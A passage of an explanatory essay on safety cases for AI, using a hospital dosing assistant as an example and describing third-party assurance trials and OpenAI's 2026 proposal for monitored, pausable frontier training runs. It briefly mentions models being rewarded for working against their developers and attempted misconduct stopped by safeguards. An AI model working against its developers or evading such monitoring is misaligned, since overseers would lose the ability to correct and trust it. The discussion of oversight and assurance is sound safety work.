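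Suppose the operator now lets the network stay in control for longer, to clear the runway sooner, and the barrier fails four times in ten runs, though no aircraft leaves the runway. When Denney and Pai put these failures into their risk model, the estimated chance of such an accident rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, or 1.49 times the approved level. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the estimate reaches about 24 in 100,000, above the acceptable limit, even though no accident has occurred.

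They call this gradual loss of safety margins practical drift. It usually comes from well-meant attempts to work faster, and each uneventful day makes the change seem harmless. On Ward 6, nurses might start skipping the confirmation step during busy hours. Denney and Pai insist that the operator keep counting violations of the original requirement even after relaxing it. So the hospital should count every skipped confirmation, even those a manager has allowed.

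The figures are illustrative, and ten runs is a very small sample. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would exceed the limit of two failures about 47% of the time by chance. The calculation also combines new runs with old tests, so four failures in ten runs lower the estimated reliability only from 75% to 71%, even though the operator has changed the barrier. A hospital could understate a problem in the same way. If the assistant made 7 errors in 1,000 laboratory questions and 30 in 1,000 ward questions, the combined error rate would be 1.85%, while the rate on the ward would be 3%.

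An indicator for the hospital's certificate should therefore use ward data alone and a longer exposure:

- **Metric:** wrong dosing answers that a pharmacist finds in a random sample of the ward's logs
- **Threshold:** no more than 20
- **Exposure:** 1,000 answers each month

If the pharmacist finds a 21st wrong answer, the certifier suspends the certificate and the hospital turns off dosing answers until the vendor has found the cause and passed a new assessment. This rule would suspend an assistant with a true error rate of exactly 1.3% by chance in about one month in 40, and it would catch a rise to 3% about 97% of the time. At one minute per answer, the pharmacist would spend about 17 hours a month on the sample.

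A monthly count is too slow for an emergency. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a faster rule that OpenAI applies to training, evaluations and some other uses of its most capable models. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The hospital could apply the same rule whenever a nurse reports that a patient was hurt after staff followed the assistant's advice.

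Incidents can also improve the battery. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a new model for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. According to OpenAI's own findings, improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer in use. Ward 6 could send each confirmed error to the laboratory as the basis for several new questions.

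The safety case also has to be updated for each new version of the product. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each safety claim as a machine-readable record with its metric, value, evidence and conditions, and attaching it to one exact version of a component. An automatic gate blocks any release that lacks a required result or misses a threshold. Under such a system, dosing results from version 3.1 of the assistant could not be used to approve version 3.2 for the ward.

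Combining the records is harder. In one of Zhao's examples, two models vote on an answer, and the cautious rule gives the pair the lower of their two robustness scores. That rule would be too optimistic for a chain of steps that must all succeed. If the assistant finds the right page of the drug guide 80% of the time and reads pages correctly 60% of the time, the rule would give a score of 60%, but the assistant might do both as little as 40% of the time.

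### A trial of third-party assurance

A hospital may want an outsider to examine the whole argument, including how the vendor decided to build the product. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to the people affected by the system and collects data and documents. For each stage of the work, the assessor separately rates how the team worked and what it produced, using a four-level scale. One of the four possible overall grades is that the assessor did not get enough access to judge, so a vendor cannot pass by withholding information.

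Two of the researchers tried the method on two real systems. One was a document-tagging tool that a large private firm had already abandoned, and they interviewed four employees about it. The other was a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people about that one, including three who would use it.

The interviews uncovered problems that a test battery would have missed. The firm's managers had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user could find no concrete information about the tool's effects on the people it was meant to help. Both teams had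 also changed over time, which left gaps in what people knew about earlier work.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the method was sound and expected professionals to be able to use it. Some warned that assessors might reach different judgments about the same system, and that the resulting mistakes could be severe. One could not imagine any of their past employers agreeing to third-party assurance.

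The trial showed that the method can find problems, but not that it makes systems safer. The researchers didn't collect data on either system's performance, so they tested only half of a method meant to cover both process and results. They also based the rating scale partly on the interviews about the first system, so that system is a weak test of the scale. A university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC paid for part of the work. Kim and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and want long-term studies that compare teams using the method with teams that don't.

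### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models) may continue. OpenAI made the proposal in the same weeks that it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Ideally, it wants these documents to be full safety cases, but it calls this an "aspirational north star". It accepts that AI models are hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear power plants, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour.

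The guidelines cover how a model learns to behave, how its surroundings contain it and how staff monitor it. A Chinese-language news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
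4. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.
5. If a new finding could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the affected training.

After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause and publish its findings. In the fifth step, much as with the Ward 6 indicator, a defeater stops the activity until someone repairs the argument. But OpenAI's own managers hold the vetoes, so this remains a first-party assessment.

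According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the September guidelines but thought that following all of them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. A hospital has a similar reason to record the wrong doses that nurses catch, since they show how much it depends on its last check.

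### Can a safety case be trusted?

A vendor that wants to sell its assistant can, without lying, choose favourable evidence and write a persuasive argument around it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, argued in an October essay that the company moves from launch to launch with too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes his complaint as one about culture rather than a missing rule, so a requirement to write safety cases might not satisfy him.

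A written dissent helps only if its author is free to be critical, which is easier for someone outside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a pilot that the company says will complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi considers the assessors credible but says they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

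A hospital could hire its own critic, paid for finding defeaters and bound by independence rules like those for auditors. The critic's job is also easier when the claim is narrow and explicit. "Safe to deploy" is hard to disprove, but a pharmacist can check whether night-shift nurses catch nine in ten planted errors.

Nobody knows how to put a reliable number on confidence in the whole argument. The pharmacist can calculate a limit on wrong answers, but she has no comparable method for the claim that the hazard analysis found every important way to hurt a patient, so a precise-looking total could hide a guess. Even Denney and Pai accept that concerns about putting numbers on very rare events are legitimate. They suggest that measures of relative risk, such as the 1.49 in their example, partly avoid the problem. But a ratio of 1 will not reveal whether the approved level was badly wrong to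 begin with.

The hospital can still find out which doubts would change its decision. On Ward 6, the expected number of injuries rises above one a year if nurses catch less than about 89% of dangerous answers. The pharmacist should therefore give the nurses' catch rate more attention than another 10,000 test questions. If nobody can measure a claim, the hospital should state it in words instead of assigning it a number, and list the evidence for it and the possible reasons to doubt it. A hospital that relies on a test score alone also faces the doubt about unknown hazards, but nobody there has to write it down.

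Safety cases are also harder to compare than scores. If three vendors submit 80-page arguments with different assumptions, the pharmacist may need weeks to rank them, and another pharmacist could rank them differently. A shared structure and rating scale, like the one Kim and colleagues developed, would help, but some of their experts warned that assessors might still disagree. The hospital could write the top claim itself, set the acceptable number of injuries and require every vendor to use the same indicators.

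The best reason to keep a fixed battery as a minimum requirement is that all three vendors would take the same tests before anyone read their arguments. The hospital could then reject weak products early and compare the rest on at least one kind of evidence that the vendors hadn't selected. A product would need both a passing score and a safety argument with a hazard analysis, and strength in one would not make up for a failure in the other. Batteries also contain faulty questions, so vendors should be able to challenge individual ones. If a challenge succeeds, the laboratory should remove that question for every applicant and leave the threshold unchanged.
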